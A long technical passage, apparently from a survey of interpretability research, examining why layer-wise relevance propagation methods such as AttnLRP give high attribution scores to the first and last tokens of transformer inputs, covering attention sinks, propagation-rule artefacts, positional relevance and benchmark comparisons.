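Other work also supports the view that small values can matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process sound and video, describes the sink's value as a shared bias that attention adds to the output at every position. Rotating the heads' outputs towards that value improved performance. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "computationally active" sinks, which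 have large values, from sinks that attract attention but contribute little to the output. The start token's true contribution may therefore differ a lot between heads and models, and a correct attribution method would have to reflect that.

### Needing a token and explaining an answer

Much of the evidence on the first token concerns what a model needs in order to work, which may not usefully explain its output, just as oxygen is necessary for a house fire but doesn't usefully explain it. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, the researchers trained small models with a start token fixed at the front of every input. Removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. A model trained without a fixed start token did equally well with or without one, with losses of 2.69 and 2.70, so a model needs whatever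 it has learned in training to expect at the front.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the first tokens matters. When they replaced the book's first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as the 5.40 with the original tokens. With neither, it was 5,158. The test is less informative about prompts, because for most of the book the original four tokens were thousands of tokens away from the word being predicted and would have helped little with the prediction anyway. In a prompt that begins "Translate into French", the first word can serve as a sink, but its meaning is also necessary for the task.

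Studies of how the sink arises also suggest that it depends on position. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced it in Llama 2 to two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in a later feed-forward layer respond to the mark by making that token's vector very long. GPT-2 adds a separate vector for each position to the word's embedding, so the effects of word and position can be tested separately. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, did this on 300 inputs of text, mathematics and code. Setting the first word's embedding to zero left 99.7% of the attention on the first position, while giving that position the second position's vector left only 3%. They stress that other architectures must produce their sinks differently, because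 models without GPT-2's components have sinks too.

Whether the model needs the start token is a separate question from whether it needs the heads that attend to it. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) switched off heads one at a time in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Switching off a head that gave most of its attention to the start token hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Removing an eighth of Gemma's heads, starting with the strongest sinks, lowered its average accuracy on eight tests from 64.8% to 64.1%. But removing a quarter of Llama's heads lowered its MMLU score from 65.3% to 52.4%.

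These results are consistent because the interventions change different things. Switching off a dormant head removes a short, nearly constant vector. Deleting the start token affects every head that attended to it, because softmax moves that attention to other tokens, whose values are larger. Most of the damage then comes from what the other tokens add, which a method that divides up the original computation does not capture. Leave-one-out scores include this damage, which is one reason they can differ so much from relevance at the first position.

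Cunningham and Cirone found the same distinction when they repeated their removal test without protecting the sinks. When they ranked tokens by attention, the sinks came first, and the models collapsed as soon as the sinks' values were removed. When they ranked tokens by contribution, the sinks came lower, and performance declined more gradually. In Qwen3 8B, which has several sinks, removing even the tokens with the lowest contributions soon hurt performance, because they included some sinks that the model relied on heavily despite their small contributions.

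A value-weighted LRP score is closer to a measure of how much a position contributed to the output than of how much the output needed it. If the start token scores 40 for "dogs", then under the rule in use, that position added 40 to the logit. A constant can legitimately do this, just as an output bias can favour common words over rare ones, and it can even favour "dogs" over "toys". But the start token's value is the same in every prompt, so it can't explain why the model answers differently when the prompt mentions hamsters.

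When the model has no start token and "Please" comes first, its relevance score could be due to the word itself or to its position. Replacing "Please" with a line break, following Xiao and colleagues, would help to show which. If the answer and the score both stay about the same, the score is due to the position.

Inputs that consist entirely of one repeated token could also test whether the attention sink makes the first token's relevance high. Gu and colleagues found that the sink at the first position disappears in Llama models on such inputs, because all the copies have the same internal state and share the attention. If the sink is the cause, relevance should spread over the copies too, and a first token that kept its high score would count against this explanation.

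## The view that the end scores come from the propagation rules

LRP's relevance scores can change while the model's outputs stay exactly the same, and a user learns nothing about the model's behaviour from such a change. As You and colleagues show, AttnLRP's rule for products has the same problem. They also found that AttnLRP agrees less well with leave-one-out scores than the fixed-attention rule does. They didn't measure the first and last tokens separately, so applying their results to the end scores requires further argument.

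### One function written in two ways

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They argue that an attribution method should give two such networks the same scores, a requirement known as implementation invariance, because attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, regardless of how the network is implemented. Training can also produce different weights that compute the same function, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which weights it produces. Ordinary gradients meet the requirement because of the chain rule. LRP replaces gradients with ratios, for which the chain rule does not hold in general.

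You and colleagues extend this criticism to products, which attention depends on. In their example, a network can compute the product of 2, 3 and 4 in two orders. AttnLRP splits the relevance of each multiplication equally between its two factors:

| | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out score, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

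Each multiplication halves the share of every input that passes through it. In the first order, the 4 passes through one multiplication and the other inputs pass through two. If the software treated the whole product as one operation, the rule of Achtibat and colleagues would assign 8 to each input. Attention, however, multiplies queries by keys and then multiplies the resulting weights by values.

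In a standard transformer, softmax comes between these two products, so regrouping them would change the function. Linear attention leaves softmax out, so $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ give the same result. You et al. built one small network for each order, with shared weights, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits from 14 × 14 pixel images. Accuracy was 85%.

AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other. Their correlation with leave-one-out scores, which come from setting one pixel at a time to zero, was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other, so neither order approximated leave-one-out usefully. Integrated gradients, which satisfies implementation invariance by design, scored both networks identically, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method can satisfy implementation invariance and still poorly predict the effect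 of removing an input.

In a language model with linear attention, the order of multiplication would affect how much relevance the last token keeps. The query gets a quarter of a head's relevance if the model multiplies queries by keys first, and half if it multiplies keys by values first. A query's relevance stays at the attending position, so multiplying keys by values first would double what the last token keeps through its query. This follows from the equal split, but You and colleagues did not test it.

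A defender of LRP can reply that the method describes what a model computed with, and that the two orders of multiplication produce different intermediate results (6 in one case and 12 in the other). That is a fair point for someone studying a network's internals, but a user looking for keywords has no reason to care about the order.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores in BERT

The main experiment used two BERT-base classifiers, one for the short film reviews in SST and one for the longer ones in IMDB. To get leave-one-out scores, the researchers masked one token at a time, so that no position could attend to it, and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. For each text, they correlated these changes with the relevance scores, then averaged the correlations across texts.

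They also ran the kind of deletion test that Achtibat and colleagues used. A larger gap between the two orders of removal means a better ranking.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
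| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Fixed-attention rule | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, holding the attention weights fixed more than doubled the correlation. On IMDB it made almost no difference, which You and colleagues suggest may be because the words in longer texts are more correlated with each other.

You et al. then applied the fixed-attention rule to some layers and AttnLRP to the rest. On SST, switching layer 10 alone to the fixed-attention rule raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, more than any other single layer. Switching the last six layers raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for all twelve, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the middle and later layers cause most of the error. The IMDB results support this less clearly. Switching the first seven, eight or nine layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but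 switching the last two lowered it to 0.20.

You et al. attribute the bias towards the first and last tokens to the softmax rule, but their comparison doesn't isolate that rule's effect. The fixed-attention rule skips softmax, but it also sends all of a head's relevance to the values, whereas AttnLRP sends half. Either difference could explain the result on SST.

The halving also affects the end scores. Relevance that stays in the residual stream at the last position keeps its full size, while relevance that moves to another token through the values is halved at every attention layer it passes through. If a word's content reached the last position through two successive heads, AttnLRP would give the word a quarter of what the fixed-attention rule gives it along that path. Some of the missing relevance comes back through queries and keys, and softmax absorbs the rest. In the earlier example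 with a start token, a keyword and a last token, the last token gets 75% of the relevance that reaches the tokens under the fixed-attention rule and 93% under AttnLRP.

The amount absorbed can be large. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that AttnLRP retained 29% of the relevance in their test on image models, while the fixed-attention rule retained 82%. The share absorbed may be quite different in a language model.

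### What the softmax rule does with equal attention scores

You et al. give two reasons why the softmax rule might cause errors. The first is that softmax gives every token a positive weight even if all the attention scores are equal. They argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the tokens, although removing any one of them might change very little.

AttnLRP's softmax rule multiplies by the attention score, so if all the attention scores are zero, every token gets zero relevance rather than an equal share, and the constant absorbs all the relevance. Any even spread must therefore come through the values. The fixed-attention rule sends twice as much relevance through the values, so this argument can't explain why that rule agrees better with leave-one-out scores.

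The second reason holds up better. The rule relies on a linear approximation around the actual attention scores, which can be badly wrong about what happens when a token disappears. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens with values of 3 and 1, so that its output is 2. Without the first token the output would be 1, and without the second it would be 3. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 1 and −1, whatever attention score the two tokens share. AttnLRP's scores depend on it heavily:

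| Shared attention score | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.38 | −0.38 |
| 20 | 3.25 | −2.25 |

The fixed-attention rule gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5 in every row. The second token's score has the wrong sign, but the scores don't vary with a number that has no effect on the output.

### Adding a constant to every attention score

The same thing happens in the example with three positions, where the start token, the keyword and the last token had attention scores of 2.08, 0 and 0. Adding 1 to each leaves the attention weights at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the output at 2.0. But the softmax rule now assigns −0.43 to the start token's attention score instead of −0.29, and the other two attention scores, which had no relevance, get 0.12 and 0.02. Half of each amount goes to the token's key and half to the last token's query, which gives these totals:

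| | Start token | Keyword | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, original attention scores | −0.05 | 0.15 | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP, 1 added to each | −0.12 | 0.21 | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP, 1 subtracted from each | 0.02 | 0.09 | 1.29 |
| Fixed-attention rule, all three cases | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |

This example uses invented numbers, so it illustrates the rule and is not a finding about a trained model. It shows that a constant that has no effect on the model's output can change even the sign of the start token's relevance.

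Adding a constant $c$ changes a token's relevance through its key by

$$\frac{c}{2}\Bigl(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Bigr),$$

where $s_i$ is the token's attention weight and $R_i$ the relevance that reached that weight. These changes sum to zero over the tokens, but they are not equally large. An attention sink has far more attention than relevance, so its change is big, while the opposite change is spread over all the other tokens. If a start token had 80% of the attention and a value of zero, its relevance would change by $-0.4c$ times the relevance that reached the weights. In a prompt of 100 other tokens, each of them would gain about a hundredth of that on average. An arbitrary constant would therefore show up in a heatmap mainly at the first token.

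Whether this happens in practice depends on where the constant comes from. One obvious possible source is the bias that some models add to every key. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove that this bias raises all of a query's attention scores by the same amount and so has no effect. When they replaced the key biases in a RoBERTa-large classifier with random numbers between −5 and 5, accuracy on SST-2 stayed at 96.4%. Doing the same to the query biases lowered it to 70.1%.

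A key bias would not distort AttnLRP's scores, however, because the bias absorbs the relevance it creates. In the example, the keyword's extra 0.06 would go to the bias. The scores would change only if the constant came from the tokens, which is possible if their vectors all share some direction. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) points out that, in a model without normalization, a constant direction can act as a bias. Two models could then compute the same function but get different relevance scores, because one has a key bias and the other a shared direction. In Llama and Qwen, though, position is encoded by rotating queries and keys, so a shared direction would not add exactly the same amount to every attention score.

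The fixed-attention rule ignores attention scores, but a constant can still distort its relevance scores. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted 1 from every pixel in images of handwritten digits and changed the biases in a network's first layer to compensate. The outputs and gradients stayed the same, but LRP's heatmap changed. When they added a checkerboard pattern to the images and cancelled it in the same way, the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap.

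The start token's relevance could similarly come from how the model stores a constant. In the example, the three values are 0.25, 3 and 1. Suppose each includes the same 0.25. Because attention weights sum to one, the head outputs this 0.25 wherever it attends. The fixed-attention rule gives the start token a score of 0.20 if the 0.25 comes from a direction that the token vectors share, but nothing if it comes from a bias added to the values, because the bias then absorbs the relevance.

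Rules that keep only positive contributions can fail more severely. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an extra linear layer that leaves an image classifier's function unchanged but causes LRP to assign nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that have no connection to the output. Voita and colleagues used a positive-only rule when they averaged relevance by position in a translation model, so their result for the end-of-sentence token could in principle be wrong for the same reason. But an ordinary translation model is unlikely to contain such a contrived layer.

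### Problems with the leave-one-out comparison

The fixed-attention rule didn't do consistently better in the deletion tests. AttnLRP had a slightly larger gap on SST, 0.83 against 0.79, but fixed attention had the larger gap on IMDB. The SST difference is too small to show which rule is better, since using AttnLRP in the first layer and fixed attention in the other eleven gave a gap of 0.98.

Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. Its deletion gap on IMDB was 3.14, less than half the gap for either version of LRP. It underrates repeated words, which matters more in a long review than in a single sentence.

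Another concern, which You and colleagues acknowledge, is that masking a word may change a model's output because the input looks strange and not because the word was important. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that inputs with erased, replaced or masked tokens were often out of distribution for an instruction-tuned Gemma model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends training models on inputs with missing tokens before explaining their outputs, and found that this made such inputs much less unusual for the model. You and colleagues instead used standard public classifiers.

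Masking causes difficulty at the ends of the input. If a BERT classifier's CLS token is masked, other positions can no longer attend to it, but the classifier still computes its output from the CLS position. The leave-one-out score therefore misses much of the CLS token's contribution. LRP, by contrast, starts propagating relevance backward from that position and may assign a lot of it to CLS.

A single token like this can dominate a correlation. Suppose relevance and leave-one-out scores match exactly for 19 tokens, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while a twentieth token has a relevance of 10 and a leave-one-out score of 0. The correlation over all 20 tokens is 0.41. You et al. don't report results both with and without CLS and SEP, so the difference between 0.22 and 0.52 could reflect how the two rules treat these tokens as much as how they treat words. Repeating the calculation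 without CLS and SEP would be an easy way to check.

### The first and last tokens under both rules

The softmax rule can't be the only source of high scores at the start token, because the fixed-attention rule also produced one in the Mount Everest example. AttnLRP, which propagates relevance through softmax, gave its highest score in the same example to the correct answer. This is a single prompt, but it goes against the simple claim that propagating relevance through softmax creates the problem and holding attention fixed removes it.

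The last token's score depends less on the choice between the two rules, because both leave some relevance at the last position. The rules affect how much stays there and how large it looks relative to the other tokens' relevance, and AttnLRP's halving of the value path probably exaggerates the last token's relevance. Both this and the effect of a shared constant on the start token are inferences from the formulas. You et al. studied only BERT and small digit-recognition networks, not decoder-only language models.

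One could test this view directly by rewriting a model such as Llama in an equivalent form, for example by moving a direction that all its token vectors share into explicit biases, and computing relevance before and after. If the start token's score changed a lot while every output stayed the same, the score would be hard to defend as a fact about the model. If the score barely changed, the rules would be a less likely explanation for it.

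As a remedy, You et al. propose treating larger parts of an attention layer as single operations, though they didn't test this. A similar change makes LRP's scores more stable in image networks, where a normalization layer is merged with the layer before it. In transformers, it would remove the dependence on the order of multiplication and might reduce the error from softmax. But the causal mask would still keep some relevance at the last position and let relevance build up at the first.

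## The view that position needs a relevance score of its own

A transformer needs both the identity and the position of each token, but the versions of LRP covered so far score only the token. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman, Chefer and Wolf (2025) argue that a token's position should get relevance too. If the first and last tokens score highly because of their positions, a separate score for position might show it.

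### How a model knows the order of its tokens

Without a causal mask, attention doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so shuffling them only shuffles the outputs in the same way. The model therefore needs a signal for position, called a positional encoding, to distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog".

Older models add this signal to the input. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$ and $p_i$ is a vector for the position, the first layer receives $z_i = e_i + p_i$. GPT-2 and BERT learn one such vector for each position during training. The original transformer calculated it from sines and cosines instead:

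$$p_{i,2d} = \sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2d/D}}\right), \qquad p_{i,2d+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2d/D}}\right),$$

where $D$ is the length of the vector. The early components change quickly from one position to the next and the later ones slowly.

Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use rotary encoding, according to the overview in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Each attention layer splits the queries and keys into pairs of components and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, without adding anything to the embeddings. Suppose a pair is (1, 0) in both the query and the key, and the angle is 0.5 radians per position. For a query at position 5 and a key at position 3, the angles are 2.5 and 1.5, and the dot product is cos(1), or 0.54. Positions 105 and 103 give the same result, because position affects the dot product only through the distance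 between the two tokens. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) notes that this kind of encoding leaves no lasting trace of position in a model's internal vectors, unlike a vector added at the input.

Rotary encoding lets a head choose a token by its position alone. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that a single rotary head can reliably attend to the previous token, while a single head without positional encoding cannot, because it can't tell two copies of the same word apart. If a rotary head copies a word it chose by position, LRP can give relevance to the word but has no score for the position that determined the choice.

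Some recent models mix these designs. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists GLM-5, which rotates 64 components and leaves 192 unrotated, and Kimi K3, which has no explicit position encoding in its queries and keys and gets token order from a separate decay mechanism.

### Two kinds of relevance for each token

Bakish and colleagues redefine the input as pairs of a token and its position. With $K$ layers, the input at position $i$ is

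$$\bigl(E_i,\,(P_{i,1},\dots,P_{i,K})\bigr),$$

where $E_i$ is the token's embedding and $P_{i,k}$ is the positional signal in layer $k$. Models that add the encoding at the input need only one $P_i$. Separating the two is not new outside LRP. Captum's *Bert SQUAD Interpret*, a tutorial for a library of attribution methods, sets up separate baselines for BERT's word, token-type and position embeddings.

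For an encoding that the model adds to the embedding, the epsilon rule for addition is enough:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i).$$

Sinusoidal encodings follow the same rule, with the calculated vectors in place of learned ones.

Rotary encoding needs a rule in every layer. AttnLRP, on which the method builds, assigns relevance to the rotated queries $\tilde Q_i$ and keys $\tilde K_i$. It then treats the rotation as a fixed weight and passes everything on to the unrotated vectors. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation matrix $R_{i,k}$ as a factor in its own right and apply AttnLRP's equal split:

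$$R(R_{i,k}) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde Q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde K_i).$$

The positional half stops there. The other half continues into earlier layers, where attention can still move it to other tokens.

The final score adds up the relevance of the embedding and of the position in all layers, after replacing every negative component with zero:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_d \bigl[R(E_i)_d\bigr]^+ + \sum_k\sum_{d'} \bigl[R(P_{i,k})_{d'}\bigr]^+ .$$

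The reason they give for dropping negative values is that negative relevance from the last layers could otherwise cancel positional relevance from other layers.

### Whether leaving position out violates conservation

When a model adds position encodings at the input, the relevance of $z_i$ belongs partly to the word and partly to the position, so reporting only the word's part omits the position's. Bakish and colleagues measured the omitted share in DeiT, a family of image classifiers that treat patches of a picture as tokens. Position received 16.75% of the relevance in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base.

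But the loss of relevance depends on where the backward pass stops. A user who stops at $z_i$ and assigns all its relevance to the token loses none, although the token's score then combines the relevance of the word and its position. Conservation therefore requires counting the position's share, but not reporting it separately.

The argument doesn't apply to rotary models such as Llama, because AttnLRP already passes all the relevance through the rotation. Bakish and colleagues prove only that their own rule also conserves relevance in these models. Their proof assumes that the rest of the backward pass loses no relevance, but AttnLRP's softmax rule absorbs some. Their final score doesn't conserve relevance for either type of encoding. For example, a token whose components have relevance of +5 and −4 scores 5 instead of 1.

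For models that encode position inside attention, they instead argue that existing rules give unfaithful explanations. Their example is a two-token input to a single attention head with ALiBi, which changes attention scores in proportion to distance. All query and key weights are zero, and every token has the same constant value $b$. Existing rules give both tokens zero relevance, even though the output depends on their positions.

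That dependence arises only because the example skips softmax and multiplies the raw attention scores by the values. With softmax, the attention weights sum to one, so the output is $b$ at every position, regardless of the tokens and their order. Zero relevance would then be correct. A head that attends to the previous token is a better example of what the existing rules miss, but even for that head they assign relevance to the word it copied.

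### Results for text and images

Like Ali and colleagues, Bakish and colleagues ran activation and pruning tests, which restore or remove tokens in order of relevance. They tested three models fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews, including a version of Llama 2 quantized to store its weights less precisely. They also tested Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning, on multiple-choice questions and next-word prediction in Wikipedia articles. The table shows the area under the squared-error curve, where lower is better.

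| Model and task | Activation: AttnLRP | Activation: position only | Activation: combined | Pruning: AttnLRP | Pruning: position only | Pruning: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 | 6.55 | 6.82 | 6.33 |
| Llama 2 7B quantized, reviews | 11.35 | 10.73 | 10.14 | 10.07 | 10.77 | 9.69 |
| TinyLlama, reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 | 4.03 | 3.95 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 66.40 | 61.01 | 61.29 | 68.86 | 63.14 | 63.42 |
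| Llama 3 8B, next word | 41.70 | 40.54 | 40.47 | 42.00 | 40.80 | 40.74 |

The combined score beat AttnLRP in every column except TinyLlama's pruning test, where it was slightly worse. The 51.41% improvement that the paper advertises for TinyLlama came from the position-only score. The combined score improved on AttnLRP by 39%.

The other measure, the area under the activation curve, improved slightly, from 0.779 to 0.796 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-word prediction. Position alone did worse than AttnLRP on this measure for all three review models.

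It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from position. When the researchers removed the layer-by-layer sum of positive relevance, the activation area for Llama 2 7B fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. They don't report a version of AttnLRP that discards negative relevance in the same way, so discarding it could account for some of the gain.

In tests that deleted the least relevant image patches first, the combined score raised the area under the accuracy curve from 52.2 to 55.0 for DeiT Base and from 43.8 to 50.1 for Tiny (higher is better). In tests that deleted the most relevant patches first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons. Its heatmaps overlapped slightly more with hand-labelled outlines of objects, with the overlap rising from 50.1% to 51.4% for Base and from 52.9% to 55.9% for Tiny. In the sample pictures, positional relevance spread over a whole bird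 or snake, while AttnLRP highlighted a few patches, such as a beak.

### What the positional score measures in a rotary model

The strong results for position alone are surprising, since one would expect a film review's words to matter more than their positions. The rule may explain this, because it gives the rotation half of the relevance that reaches each query and key, whatever the angle. The position-only score therefore largely reflects which tokens had influential queries and keys, which also depend on the words.

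The problem is clearest for the start token. Software for Llama models usually numbers positions from zero, so the start token's rotation angle is zero and its key is unchanged. The rule still assigns half of the key's relevance to position.

The split also depends on how one writes the formula, an objection that You and colleagues raise against AttnLRP's products in general. With separate rotations for the query and the key, position gets half of the relevance of an attention score. A single rotation for the distance between the tokens would give the same attention score. Position would then get a third of the relevance if the software treated query, rotation and key as one product, and a quarter if it rotated the key first and then multiplied by the query.

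The ALiBi rule has a worse version of this problem. It divides the relevance of the distance $i-j$ between two positions in proportion to $i$ and $-j$. For tokens at positions 100 and 99, a relevance of 1 is split into +100 and −99, but for positions 2 and 1 it is split into +2 and −1, although the distance is the same. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign; without it, relevance isn't conserved.) In a long prompt, the position numbering alone could inflate the last token's score. Bakish and colleagues didn't test any ALiBi models.

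### What it could show about the first and last tokens

Bakish and colleagues don't report scores by position, and their two sample heatmaps for film reviews show no start token, so any link between their method and the high scores of the first and last tokens is an inference.

The method probably changes little for the last token of a Llama prompt. Much of that token's relevance may stay in the residual stream, which contains no rotation, so the method would count it as relevance of the word. In the single-head example with a start token, a keyword and a last token, AttnLRP gave scores of −0.05, 0.15 and 1.30. If the rotations take half of the relevance of the start token's key and half of that of the last token's query, each half is −0.07, and the final sum drops both because they are negative. If each token has only one component, the combined scores are then 0.03, 0.15 and 1.38, so the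 last token stands out slightly more than under AttnLRP.

The first token could have a high score because of its place in the text even if its positional encoding played no part. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested this for attention sinks in five rotary models, using 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens each, without a start token. They gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position and counted the heads with a sink at the first token, using the 30% threshold of Gu and colleagues. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of such heads fell only from 92.2% to 91.3%. The largest drop in any model was 2.4 percentage points, and in two models the share rose.

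They then forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, as the causal mask forces the first token to do. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 0.1% to 74.2% in Llama 3.2 3B and from zero to 50.9% in Qwen2 7B. The effect was much weaker in Mistral 7B. Kiya and colleagues suggest that a token becomes a sink when attention passes on only that token's own value. They changed only the rotation of the key, so the experiment doesn't exclude every effect of rotary encoding. But it suggests that the mask matters more, and the positional rules assign no relevance to the mask.

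The first token's identity also matters. When Kiya and colleagues moved Llama 3.2 3B's start token to position 16, 43.1% of heads had a sink there, while 88.6% still had one at the first position.

Gu and colleagues found similar evidence in small models they trained. Attention sinks formed at the first token with all five position encodings they tried, and also with none. The share of heads with a sink was 18.2% with rotary encoding, 20.4% with no encoding and 33.1% with learned position vectors.

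GPT-2 is a better candidate for the method, because its sink depends on the first position's vector. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the first feed-forward network turns this vector into a signal that later layers use. If LRP traces that signal back correctly, it should assign most of the first token's relevance to its position vector and little to the word. This would be a good test of the method, because the cause of the sink is known independently of LRP.

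Even then, the combined score would hide the result, because it adds the position's relevance back to the token's. Dropping negative values could also make the bias worse in rotary models. For example, if the start token's position has a relevance of −3 in a late layer and +4 in an early one, the signed total is 1, but the combined score counts 4. Showing the two parts separately, with their signs, would avoid both problems, and the rules already calculate both parts.

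## Tests against known answers and explanations of a choice between two outputs

Grammar can be used to test relevance scores without removing any tokens. Arras and colleagues built a benchmark on subject–verb agreement. If a model chooses "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", an explanation of that choice should point to "keys". The benchmark's results are some of the best evidence that LRP does not always favour the first and last tokens.

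### A benchmark with a known answer

The sentences come from an older data set for testing grammar, which took them from Wikipedia. According to Arras and colleagues, one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number, like "cabinet" in the example, stand between each subject and its verb, so a model can't succeed by relying on the nearest noun. They used a parser to find each verb's subject and dropped doubtful cases, which left 28,786 sentences. GPT-2 and Llama received only the text before the verb, with median lengths of 8 and 9 tokens. BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked, with a median length of 28 tokens.

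The main alternative to LRP in the comparison was ALTI-Logit, introduced in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023). It calculates how much each attention layer adds to the logit and traces these amounts back to the input tokens. If a vector in a middle layer adds 10 to the logit and half of that vector comes from one word, the word gets 5. It does not divide the feed-forward networks' contributions among the tokens.

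Arras and colleagues measured agreement with the known answer in four ways:

- The pointing game counts how often the subject is among the two tokens with the highest relevance.
- Mean reciprocal rank gives a sentence 1 if the subject ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third and so on, then averages over all sentences.
- Relevance mass accuracy is the subject's share of all the positive relevance.
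- Per-token accuracy looks only at signs. It counts a token as correct if it belongs to the subject and has positive relevance, or lies outside the subject and has zero or negative relevance.

The test included only sentences for which the model preferred the right verb form (92% to 97% of them). The table shows the mean reciprocal rank (higher is better).

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
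|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Gradient size | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Fixed-attention rule | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

AttnLRP was clearly the best method on both Llama models. On GPT-2 it did worse than the fixed-attention rule, and ALTI-Logit beat both. The pointing game and relevance mass accuracy mostly lead to the same conclusions.

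AttnLRP scored between 0.33 and 0.41 on per-token accuracy, worse than the 0.50 for random scores. Arras and colleagues conclude that the metric rests on a false assumption, since words other than the subject can legitimately have positive relevance. Even on Llama 3.2 1B, where AttnLRP did best, only 39% of the positive relevance fell on the subject.

The answers in such a benchmark also need checking. Arras and colleagues found that a similar test by Ferrando and colleagues used the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even if that subject belonged to another verb. With the correct subjects, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 Small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

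### How often another token outranked the subject

Arras and colleagues do not report which tokens ranked above the subject when it failed to rank first, but their figures limit how often this could have happened. On Llama 3.2 1B, AttnLRP ranked the subject first or second in 88.4% of sentences. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.814, so it must have ranked the subject first in 67% to 74% of all sentences. The start token could therefore have had the highest relevance in at most a third of sentences, which rules out a bias that dominates every explanation.

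The same calculation for the fixed-attention rule gives a much lower range, from 17% to 37%. In another 32% to 52% of sentences, exactly one token outranked the subject. The start token is a likely candidate, but nobody has published the breakdown that would confirm it.

The sample heatmaps show the five sentences with the largest logit differences for Llama 3.2 1B. AttnLRP concentrates relevance on the subject, while ALTI-Logit also gives the start token a high score. In all five sentences, however, the subject is the word immediately before the verb, so it is also the last token of the input. The heatmaps therefore show that AttnLRP avoids the start token, but they cannot distinguish a focus on the subject from a bias towards the last token.

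These five sentences also don't match the description of the data, because they have no room for another noun between the subject and the verb. If many of the other sentences are like them, a bias towards the last token would improve AttnLRP's results on the whole benchmark. A baseline that always ranks the last token first would show how serious this problem is.

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the methods rank differently across model families with such similar architectures. Llama has gated feed-forward networks, where the choice of rule matters a lot, but AttnLRP still did better on BERT, which has none.

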